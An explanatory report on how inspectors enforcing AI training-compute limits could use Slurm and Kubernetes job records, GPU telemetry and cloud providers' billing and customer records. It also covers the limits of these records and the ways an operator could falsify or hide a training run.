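# Reviewing Job Scheduler Records and Workload Logs in AI Data-Center Inspections

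## Why inspectors would want a data center's records

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Its operator keeps records of what the chips do in order to share the machines among users, find faults and send bills. Workload logs are any stored records of what the machines did. They include entries from the software that assigns work, measurements that chips and servers report about themselves (telemetry), invoices and access logs. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. Inspectors checking such a limit would need to find out what a facility did over the past weeks or months. The logs are the most direct account of this, but the party under inspection writes most of them.

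### Chips, jobs and tenants

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparison. Manufacturers typically put eight H100s in one server, though some newer systems join far more chips, such as the 72 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Fast network links connect hundreds or thousands of servers into a cluster so that many chips can work on one problem.

The operator is the organization that runs the data center and controls its management software. Some operators use all the machines themselves, while others rent computing to customers, called tenants, whose work runs side by side in the same facility. Both kinds use a job scheduler, a program such as Slurm, to assign work to machines and set when it runs. For example, a user might ask for 64 servers for three days. The scheduler holds the request in a queue until 64 servers are free, starts the work,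 and keeps a job record of who ran it, on which machines, and when it started and ended.

The work in an AI data center is mostly training and inference. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its behavior. The chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. The parameters stay fixed, and a single request needs only a small group of chips for a short time. The same chips can do both, and the two are not always easy to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model first produces large numbers of trial answers and the software then adjusts the parameters according to how good those answers were, so much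 of the run looks like inference.

### A limit on training, in FLOP and in GPU-hours

Rules on training usually set their limits in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would cap further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10^23 FLOP.

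These numbers are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, at roughly four and five times the banned level. The thresholds already in law are higher, and they trigger duties rather than a ban. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists them: the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10^26. A US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 from October 2023 until January 2025.

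A scheduler does not count FLOP. What its records yield is GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one AI chip in use or reserved for one hour. The conversion is simple in principle:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × the chip's rated speed × the share of that speed actually achieved

The draft treaty rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, or about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour at full speed. Real training runs slower because chips wait for data and for one another. If we assume half speed, as Scher and colleagues also do in their cost estimates, one GPU-hour delivers about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. The limits then translate as follows.

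| Limit | FLOP | H100 GPU-hours at half speed | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: monitoring begins | 10^22 | 5,600 | 34 minutes |
| Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models | 10^23 | 56,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Draft treaty: ban on training | 10^24 | 560,000 | 2.3 days |
| EU AI Act: safety evaluations | 10^25 | 5.6 million | 23 days |
| California SB 53: transparency duties | 10^26 | 56 million | 234 days |

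The figures are rough and could mislead an inspector in either direction. A reserved chip that sits idle adds GPU-hours but no FLOP. But an H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, and the draft treaty counts operations in whatever format the developer used if that gives the higher total. A very efficient 8-bit run could therefore reach 10^24 FLOP in as little as 140,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of the figure in the table. The limit applies to the whole run, so inspectors would also have to add up all the jobs that belong to it, including those restarted under a new job number.

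Agreements could also contain other kinds of rules. The draft treaty would limit monitored training runs to a list of approved methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a requirement to test a powerful model for its usefulness in building weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Job records help less with these rules, because a list of machines and times does not show what method a program used or how a test came out. They are most useful for checking a cap on the amount of training, which is the case assumed in what follows.

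### Why a chip count is not enough

Suppose inspectors visit a data center and count 10,000 H100s, the number the operator declared. Over the previous 30 days, those chips could have supplied 7.2 million GPU-hours. A training run at the banned level needs about 560,000 GPU-hours, or 8 percent of that total, which 2,000 of the chips could supply in twelve days. The chips could have been used all month to answer customers' questions or to complete a dozen such runs, and examining them afterwards would not show which. A training run produces a file, which the operator can copy elsewhere and then erase.

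Older arms-control inspections had an easier version of this problem. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors who find a cluster therefore still know little about whether its use breaks the rules.

The chip count still matters because it limits how much computation a facility could have done. For small sites, that limit may be all inspectors need. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, reasoning that a banned run on so little hardware would be infeasibly slow. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. For anything larger, inspectors have to account for how the chips' hours were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International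 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accordingly treats finding the chips and checking what known chips are doing as separate goals, with separate methods for each.

Inspectors who stay on site or install their own instruments can watch the chips only from the day they arrive. To learn what the chips did before then, they depend on what people and machines recorded at the time.

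### What the verification studies expect of logs

Researchers saw early on that data-center inspections would need some kind of activity record. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. Under on-site inspection, it lists chip activity logs, which inspectors could use to check that chips served their declared purposes, stayed within agreed limits and ran only licensed code. Without such logs in some form, it adds, data-center inspections would probably not detect an unauthorized training run. An agreement would require the chips themselves to keep these logs, whereas the scheduler entries and bills that operators already hold can be edited by the operator's own staff. Even so, the paper names doctoring logs as one of two ways to evade a data-center inspection, along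 with hiding hardware.

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors might use such records. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the inspectors test whether the registry is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to have allowed a violation. They call this compute accounting, and any useful disclosure of how a facility allocated its computing would have to support it. They note that one way to test a registry is to rerun a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, but no such data center exists yet. They also think it would likely be difficult to tell training from inference using outside measurements, such as power draw, if a state is trying to cheat.

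Baker and colleagues break the task down further for computing that involves thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses are what the operator says they are and that they comply with the rules. They must also rule out undeclared uses, both in known data centers and in hidden ones. The study describes six layers of evidence for doing this: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The six do not include an operator's ordinary records, which are closer to the declaration that the layers are meant to test. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but how much assurance is unclear because it depends on the loyalty and discretion of those involved.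 Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until much more research and engineering has been done.

Studies disagree about whether any of this would work today. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate agreements that regulate data-center computing as not verifiable if states implemented them now, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort, most of it spent on purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data center. Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if implemented at once. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about access. Harack and colleagues plan for the hard case, in which armies and intelligence agencies run secret work on the chips under inspection and developers can spread training over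 many small sites. The draft treaty gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and brings every sizable cluster into monitored facilities. If governments accepted those terms, verification would depend less on new technology, but whether they would is a political question that neither study can answer. The field is also small. Aaron Scher is an author of three of these five studies and Miles Brundage of two, so agreement among the studies is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones.

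### Three questions to ask of any set of records

Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip facility did carry out a banned run on 2,000 chips for twelve days, and now has to present last month's records. It could delete the entries for the run, which would leave 2,000 chips with no recorded work for twelve days. It could fill that gap with invented customer jobs. Or it could keep the correct chips and times and change only the description of the run from training to inference.

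Each of these corresponds to a question that inspectors can put to any set of records:

- Is each entry genuine? An existence test starts from a record and checks that what it describes took place. It can expose the invented jobs.
- Is the set complete? A completeness test starts from a chip and a moment and checks that a record covers it. It can expose the deletion.
- Is the work labeled truthfully? Here the entry is real and nothing is missing, so neither test finds anything wrong. Inspectors need evidence about the content of the work.

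Inspectors can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others. A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect changes or deletions made after an entry is written, but not whether the entry was true to begin with. If the operator falsely recorded a job as "inference" on the first day, the log will preserve that false entry. Similarly, a facility's records may account for every GPU-hour even if some of those hours went to a banned run recorded under another name.

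### The position in December 2026

No publicly known international agreement gives inspectors access to a data center's workload logs. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for their proposal did not exist. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing after a research workshop in April 2026, discuss an AI treaty as a future possibility and leave aside whether the United States and China could agree on one. They sketch a permanent monitoring network that would draw on power-grid data, chip exports, cloud usage patterns and voluntarily shared telemetry, with on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

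The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) is the nearest thing to outside scrutiny now under way in the United States. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest operators that rent computing to tenants, did not. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies commit to having internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee these arrangements. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

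The pledges had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The published commitments concern how models behave and do not mention scheduler records, GPU-hours or training totals. An auditor might well ask for such records, but the company that hired the auditor would decide whether to hand them over.

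## What a job record contains and what it shows

Suppose the banned run in the example above, which used 2,000 H100s for twelve days, was submitted through Slurm as usual. Slurm would have recorded which machines the run used and when it started and ended. Inspectors who obtained this record could estimate how much computing the run used, but they could not tell from it what the program did.

### From submission to stored entry

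The user writes a job script, a short file of commands, and submits it with the command sbatch. Slurm's central program, slurmctld, queues the job, starts it and generates its accounting record. It passes the record to a second program, SlurmDBD, which writes it to a MySQL or MariaDB database. Anyone with permission can then look it up with the command sacct. *Accounting and Resource Limits*, from Slurm's developer SchedMD, recommends this arrangement. Without SlurmDBD, everyone who wanted to look up a job would need the database password.

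Slurm fills in the times and machine names itself, so an ordinary user cannot misstate them, but the operator could, because it controls both programs and the database.

Sites choose how much to record. Slurm stores no accounting records unless the site turns storage on, and even then a setting called "nojobs" leaves out job information. Another setting, "nosteps", keeps each job's entry but leaves out its steps, the separate programs that the job launches through Slurm. A site can also keep a second, simpler log of completed jobs, with the user, machines, times and exit status. SchedMD calls this log "probably redundant" for a site that already keeps full accounting, but an inspector can use it to check the accounting records.

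Some gaps in the records have innocent causes. If SlurmDBD stops responding, slurmctld queues records to send later, but it starts dropping them once the queue is full. Many sites also purge old entries on a schedule. An operator who blames missing records on an outage should be able to produce other evidence of the outage.

### A sample record

The manual page for *sacct*, SchedMD's lookup command, lists more than a hundred fields, but an inspector would need only a few. The invented entries below describe the twelve-day run, which the user has labeled as inference.

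| Field | Sample entry | What it gives an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 704211 | The job's number |
| User, Account | u1047, serving | Who submitted the job and which account it ran under |
| JobName | chat-inference | A label that the user chose |
| Submit | 2026-11-02, 08:14:09 | When the request arrived |
| Start | 2026-11-02, 21:30:00 | When the chips became occupied |
| End | 2026-11-14, 21:30:00 | When they became free again |
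| NodeList | node0001 to node0250 | Which servers the job held |
| AllocTRES | 250 nodes, 2,000 GPUs | The resources Slurm allocated |
| SubmitLine | sbatch --nodes=250 --exclusive run.sh | The full submit command |
| WorkDir | /projects/chat | The folder the job worked from |
| State, ExitCode | CANCELLED by 1047, 0:0 | How the job ended |

A job that runs on 250 servers with eight chips each for 288 hours comes to 576,000 GPU-hours. The inspector can also use the node list to check the allocated-resources field. Slurm can show zero GPUs in that field, depending on how the site has configured them, and the inspector then has to multiply the number of servers by the chips per server.

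The submit command names a script, run.sh, but does not include its text. Slurm stores job scripts only if the site has enabled a setting for it, and a separate setting covers the job's environment variables, which often hold a program's options. An agreement could require operators to turn both on with little effort. The benefit would be limited, because a job script is often a few lines that call a much larger program stored elsewhere, and the user may have changed that program since the job ran.

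### Getting all the records out

An operator could give inspectors a badly incomplete export without altering any entries. By default, sacct shows only jobs since midnight on the current cluster, and an ordinary user sees only their own jobs. Inspectors would notice those limits quickly, but two others are easier to miss.

When Slurm puts an interrupted job back in the queue, the job keeps its number but gets a new submit time. The sacct command shows only the latest record for each job number unless the user requests duplicates, so a run that failed on its eleventh day and restarted could look like a one-day job.

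Searches by server return only jobs that started within the chosen dates. If inspectors asked what ran on node0001 from November 5 to November 10, a twelve-day job that started there on November 2 would not appear. SchedMD also warns that such searches are unreliable if the site adds or removes servers while jobs are running. Inspectors would do better to obtain a copy of the whole database and write their own queries.

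Inspectors would also want the scheduler's configuration for the period. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) used sacct exports from four clusters and each cluster's daily configuration. Without the configuration, it is hard to tell whether a field is missing because nothing happened or because nobody was recording it.

Even a full export does not group jobs into training runs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters, with 24,000 A100s (an older Nvidia chip) in total, that limit each job to seven days. A 60-day training run there would produce at least nine job records, and more if hardware failed. Slurm has no standard field linking separately submitted jobs from the same run. Inspectors would have to look for jobs that follow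 one another closely and have the same user, folder and number of servers.

A program's own output can often show whether separate jobs belong to the same training run. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme data center, tracked the training of two models with 104 billion and 123 billion parameters through many restarts, using the first and last iteration numbers in each submitted job's logs. If one job stops at iteration 40,000 and the next resumes from 39,500, they almost certainly belong to the same run. Slurm records where each job sent its output but does not keep the output itself.

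### Kubernetes and in-house schedulers

Many AI clusters use Kubernetes, a general system for running containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers running together on one machine. Kubernetes keeps track of the pods it is managing, but it does not come with an accounting database like Slurm's, so an operator that wants a long history has to build its own database. Acme used Slurm on its Seren cluster and Kubernetes on its Kalos cluster.

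*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of records from a shared fleet of 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba, which 81 of the company's departments used for 14 million jobs. A customized version of Kubernetes runs the fleet. Alibaba's public records compare with Slurm's as follows.

| Question | Slurm | Alibaba's public records |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit of work? | A job and its steps | A job, its tasks, and a pod for each running copy |
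| When did it run? | Submit, start and end times | The same three times, in a separate table |
| How many chips did it hold? | Allocated resources | GPUs requested, and GPU-hours allocated and used |
| What was it for? | A free-text job name | Job type and model type, supplied by the user |
| What command started it? | Submit command; script if enabled | None |
| How busy was it? | Mainly processor time and memory | GPU, processor and memory use, as hourly figures |
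| How did it end? | State and exit code | A state field, mostly "Unknown" |

Alibaba's records contain more than Slurm's about chip activity and declared purpose, but they are spread over several tables whose entries do not always match. In a separate analysis, *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, Li (2026), a researcher at Louisiana State University, tried to match 77.8 million periods of execution to the table that holds submission and start times, but only 47 percent matched. Coverage jumped around day 108 of the 185 days, and from day 110 onward nearly every GPU-hour had a match. Li treats the jump as a flaw in the data rather than a change in how Alibaba ran the machines. The public copy is also sanitized, and the company's internal records may be more complete. Still, an inspector who received such tables during an investigation could not easily tell a change of format from a deletion, and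 would need a dated history of every change to the system.

If a company wrote its own scheduler, inspectors would have no public manual to consult. They would depend on the operator's engineers to explain what each field means and when records like Slurm's exist at all. An agreement could avoid much of this dependence by specifying a minimum set of fields, such as those in the sample record, and letting each operator produce them from whatever system it has.

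### From a record to an estimate of training compute

A larger run might use 8,192 H100s for 60 days, or 11.8 million GPU-hours (8,192 × 60 × 24). At the draft treaty's rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip, the run could perform 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent of that speed, it would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

The job record gives the number of chips and the hours, but not the 40 percent figure. The table shows how much the answer depends on that figure, both for this run and for the one in the sample record.

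| Share of 16-bit peak speed | 8,192 H100s for 60 days | 2,000 H100s for 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^23 |
| 40% | 1.7 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| 50% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 100% | 4.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |

The larger run exceeds the European threshold at any share above 24 percent, so an inspector hardly needs the exact figure. The smaller run crosses the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 at about 49 percent, so the assumed share determines whether it is over the limit. The operator has a strong incentive to argue for 40 percent, which would put the run under it.

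Published figures for large training runs cluster around that level. *Tessera* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 39 percent for a trillion-parameter model at Alibaba. The paper's new software raised training speed by 20 to 33 percent over the company's previous setup, in runs on 4,096 to 12,288 chips. The chips and hours in a job record would not show such an improvement, even though each GPU-hour would deliver up to a third more FLOP.

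The percentage is also of little use unless the inspector knows which peak it was calculated from. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, measured 36 to 41 percent in benchmark training runs on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s. They divided by a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second per chip, twice the treaty's 16-bit figure of 989 trillion. Their fastest run delivered 815 trillion per chip, which is 41 percent of their peak but 82 percent of the treaty's. An inspector who multiplied the 41 percent by the treaty's figure would get half the true total.

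"GPU utilization" on an operator's dashboard usually means the share of time the chip was doing anything at all, although "utilization" can also mean the share of peak speed the chip reached. In Acme's Kalos cluster, median GPU utilization was 99 percent, while the chips' processing units were active only about 40 percent of the time. Neither figure shows what share of their peak speed the chips reached.

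An operator might also argue that the chips sat idle for much of the job, which does happen. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings every second for a month from 756 GPUs on an academic Slurm cluster. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the time no program was loaded, in some cases because the job was still downloading a model. Large training jobs seem to be much busier. On the Japanese cluster, jobs on 17 to 32 servers spent a median of about 1 percent of their time at low utilization, compared with 69 percent for jobs on a single server. A claim that 2,000 chips idled for days in the middle of a large job would therefore need telemetry to support it.

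Such telemetry is small enough for operators to keep. Lei and colleagues matched each reading to a job by its time and chip. Their compressed files took up 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day. At that rate, the 1,250 servers of a 10,000-chip facility would produce at most 125 gigabytes a day.

Inspectors can avoid part of the argument by first calculating the most computation a job could have performed. At full 8-bit speed, which no real run reaches, the 60-day job could have performed at most 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. So if the recorded chips and times are correct, and no other jobs belong to the same run, it stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, whatever its efficiency. The twelve-day job could have performed up to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the treaty's limit, and the operator would need other evidence that the true total was lower.

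### What records from real clusters look like

The Acme study remains one of the clearest pictures of what an inspector would find, though its data are now more than three years old. It covers 4,704 A100s in two clusters devoted to developing language models, from March to August 2023. The median job lasted two minutes and most jobs used a single chip, but larger jobs used most of the computing time. In Kalos, one of the two clusters, jobs on 256 or more chips took over 96 percent of GPU time. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, made up 3.2 percent of the jobs there and used 94 percent of the GPU time. Tests of finished or partly trained models made up 92.9 percent of the jobs and used 0.8 percent of the time.

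The Kalos cluster ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months, and about 640 of them accounted for nearly all the computing that a training limit would cover. An inspector could therefore concentrate on the records of those jobs.

Later data show the same pattern in a weaker form. On the Japanese cluster, which one medical language-model project had exclusive use of in early 2025, jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3 percent of the total but used 73.3 percent of GPU time. Meta's clusters served a wider range of research, and their jobs on about 4,000 chips used only 12 percent of the computing. An inspector there would also have to review many smaller jobs to account for most of the computing.

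Inspectors should also not limit themselves to jobs marked as completed. In the Japanese data, cancelled jobs used 73.5 percent of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers set a generous time limit for a training run, watch its progress and stop it when the model no longer improves. A cancelled job may therefore have produced the final model. Failed jobs were common but short, making up 16.9 percent of jobs and 0.3 percent of GPU time.

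Alibaba's fleet is the largest and most recent of these, and the least like a training cluster. Serving live requests made up more than half of its workload, and the median job lasted five hours. The largest generative AI job occupied over 2,000 high-end chips and used more than 800,000 GPU-hours. On H100s running at half their peak speed, that would be 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed the draft treaty's limit if the job was training. However, the data leave out the pretraining of the company's largest models, which Li and colleagues say typically runs on dedicated clusters, so the best public dataset lacks the jobs most relevant to an agreement. Records from a dedicated cluster would probably be even more concentrated than those from Kalos, but that is a guess.

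### What the record leaves out

The most serious omission from job records is the purpose of the code. Balamurugan and Bush (2026), in *OmniPilot*, collected 500,000 Slurm job records from Harvard's Kempner AI cluster, partly to predict how fast language models would run on different chips. They learned from the records how often jobs of each size failed to start. But they could not use them to predict speed because the records did not identify the program that each job ran, even though nobody on that cluster was trying to hide anything.

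Researchers who sort jobs by purpose mostly rely on what users wrote. The Acme team used job names and the division each job came from, Lei and colleagues searched the job information for keywords, and Alibaba's users supply the labels themselves. These methods work tolerably well when users have no reason to mislead, but users under inspection could easily name any job "chat-inference", whatever it actually does.

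The size of a job is harder to disguise. At Acme, pretraining jobs often needed more than 100 chips, while tests typically needed fewer than four. The median job in Alibaba's fleet requested two GPUs, and the median generative AI job requested four. An inference job that holds 2,000 chips for twelve days looks odd by comparison. But the operator could reply that it had started several hundred copies of a chatbot under one job number, and nothing in the sample record would contradict this.

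A second problem is that one long job can contain many pieces of work. A team might hold 2,000 chips for two months to avoid waiting in the queue, and run its own list of programs inside that allocation. If the site stores steps, Slurm records each program started with Slurm's launch command as a separate step, but it makes no separate entry for programs started in other ways. A 60-day job called "evaluation" could then include twelve days of training that have no entry of their own. The GPU-hours would still appear in the total, and the ceiling calculated from them would still hold for all the work in the job combined, but inspectors could no longer tell which hours belonged to which model.

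Finally, Slurm records only the work that goes through it. An administrator who logs in to 250 servers directly and starts a training program leaves no job record. To keep other users' jobs off those servers, the administrator could mark them as out of service, and the scheduler would then show 250 servers under repair for twelve days. Inspectors can compare that with the faults a cluster normally has. The Japanese cluster had 100 servers and recorded 21 faults in three months, some of them in network equipment. Restarting a machine fixed ten of the 21, and only three required the vendor to replace hardware. Inspectors would therefore need a strong explanation for 250 of 1,000 servers failing on the same evening and recovering together twelve days later.

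## What cloud providers know about their customers' computing

The sample record above lists a user, u1047, and an account, "serving". If the facility rents its machines to tenants, an inspector may not be able to tell from those entries which company ran the job. Operators that rent out computing, usually called cloud providers, need to know more than that to get paid, so they keep a second set of records for sales, billing and customer support. Inspectors can compare these with the scheduler's records.

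### Contracts, invoices and support tickets

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use cloud providers to oversee AI developers, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. To find out what providers already know, they read the privacy policies of large and small companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, and held six interviews with commercial providers. Providers typically hold customers' legal names, phone numbers and government-issued identity documents, along with their bank, card and tax details. They also log when users connect, from which internet addresses and on what kind of device.

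If a tenant carried out the 2,000-chip run, its contract would give the number of chips reserved and the dates. The invoice would show 576,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.15 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Support tickets could reveal more than either. If the tenant complained that a faulty server had stopped its training run at iteration 40,000, the ticket would contradict a job record labeled "chat-inference".

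Invoices are useful partly because other parties hold matching records. An operator can delete a job from its own Slurm database, but the tenant's accounts and the bank's records would still include a payment of $1.15 million. However, an invoice may not show how the chips were used, because a tenant that reserves 2,000 chips for a year usually pays the same whether it trains models on them or leaves them idle.

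Some leading AI companies run their own data centers, and a team that uses its employer's chips may receive no invoice and leave only an entry in an internal budget. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to these companies, so that none could escape oversight by classifying its computing as internal.

### Five levels of technical detail

Heim and colleagues sort the available information into five levels, from the customer's name down to the code itself.

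| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, login times | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours used | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service running | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
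| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not arise |

Billing data shows how many chips a customer was billed for and for how many hours. These figures set a ceiling on the customer's total computing, just as they do for a single job. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also recognize large training runs from cluster and server measurements. To check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data, which it normally cannot do.

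The last column covers only dishonest customers. The study assumes that the provider cooperates with its government, and a cooperative provider has little reason to falsify its bills. Under an international agreement, the provider may itself be the party under inspection, and it could alter the information at every level in the table.

Customer privacy is another constraint. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get high-level usage figures on request, while detailed records stay confidential unless an investigation or a court requires them. Inspectors could work the same way, starting with how many chips each customer used and for how many hours, then asking for more detail only about the largest customers.

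### How the type of service changes what the provider sees

How much of this a provider holds depends on what it sells. In a managed cluster, the provider runs the scheduler for the tenant. It may instead rent out virtual machines (simulated computers that can share one physical server) or "bare metal" (whole servers without the provider's software on them). Some customers rent no machines and send prompts to a finished model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The table shows what providers usually hold in each case, though contracts can change this.

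| Service | What the provider normally sees | What it normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Managed cluster | Job records, chip activity, storage use | What the code does, unless staff open the tenant's files |
| Virtual machines | Size and running time of each machine, traffic in and out | The tenant's own job records |
| Bare metal | Which servers the tenant holds, their power use and network traffic | Anything in the tenant's operating system |
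| Confidential computing | Machines, hours, power use, amount of traffic | Code and data in protected memory |
| Model access by API | Which customer used which model, and how much text it processed | What the customer does with the answers |

Managed clusters can give the provider a very detailed view. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 32 clusters from 25 companies for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds. One provider's monitoring system held live GPU activity, Slurm project names, storage use by folder and counts of requests to language models for every tenant. All of this would be useful to an inspector, but the researchers found it because the provider had mistakenly given them far too much access. They also consider it bad design when a provider's employees can read tenants' logs without permission, so a provider that follows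 their advice will have less to show an inspector.

The leading AI labs reportedly rent bare metal and generally restrict the provider to read-only access. Providers therefore know least about the work of the tenants most likely to exceed a training limit. A bare-metal tenant runs its own scheduler and owns the job records described in the previous section. Inspectors would not see those records if an agreement gave them access only to the data center's operator.

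API customers have no chips of their own, so the provider's serving jobs do the computing. Heim and colleagues leave this kind of service out of their proposal, but its billing records could still help test a claim about inference. If 2,000 chips really spent twelve days answering customers' questions, the provider should have counts of the text processed on those days and, for paying customers, matching charges. Some customers have "zero data retention" terms, under which the provider promises not to keep prompts or answers, but it still has to count the text to bill for it. For these customers, inspectors could check the totals but could not read the conversations to confirm that they took place.

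### Confidential computing and deleted prompts

Confidential computing extends this secrecy to programs while they run. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses, so that even an administrator of the server cannot read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how companies apply this to chatbots. The customer sends an encrypted prompt that only the program inside the protected machine can read. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which code is running. Anyone can compare that certificate with the fingerprint of the published source code, and public logs can preserve the certificates for later checks.

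Confidential computing would keep a tenant's code and data out of the provider's records, but it could also give inspectors better evidence than a label chosen by a user. A certificate signed by the hardware is evidence of which program ran, and the provider's staff could not change it just by editing a database. The certificate would help only if the tenant also showed inspectors the program, so that they could check that the two match.

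It is also easy to use badly. In November 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, disconnected three providers after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used the secrets. One was Phala, which sells only protected inference. According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attackers also got in through the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected area.

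Promises to delete prompts have proved unreliable too. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, report that the security company Dragos found several providers that did not practice the zero data retention they advertised, and that OpenRouter removed 125 services sold on those terms. An inspector who is told that prompts no longer exist should ask for evidence of the deletion. The records may still exist, and an operator with something to hide could cite a deletion policy to explain a gap in them.

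### Why the account name may be wrong

Even a complete customer file may name someone other than the real user. The simplest case is when a reseller rents chips in bulk and sublets them. The provider's contract and invoices name the reseller, and the reseller may be the only one who knows who its customers are. However, the monitoring system that SemiAnalysis examined showed some resellers' customers as separate users, so a provider may have technical records of people whose identity documents it has never seen.

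Shell companies are harder to deal with because their documents are genuine. The provider can verify that the company exists and still not know who controls it. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. They think such checks are realistic because very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. The checks would be much less realistic under the draft treaty, which bans training runs that cost little more than a million dollars, because many ordinary businesses spend that much on computing.

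Work run with stolen credentials appears under the name of a company that doesn't know about it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a growing trade in stolen access to language models, based on break-ins that Google's security staff investigated. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organizations. Several victims had never activated the AI services that appeared on their bills, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). One illicit reseller charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, and a victim company was left with nearly $1 million in costs.

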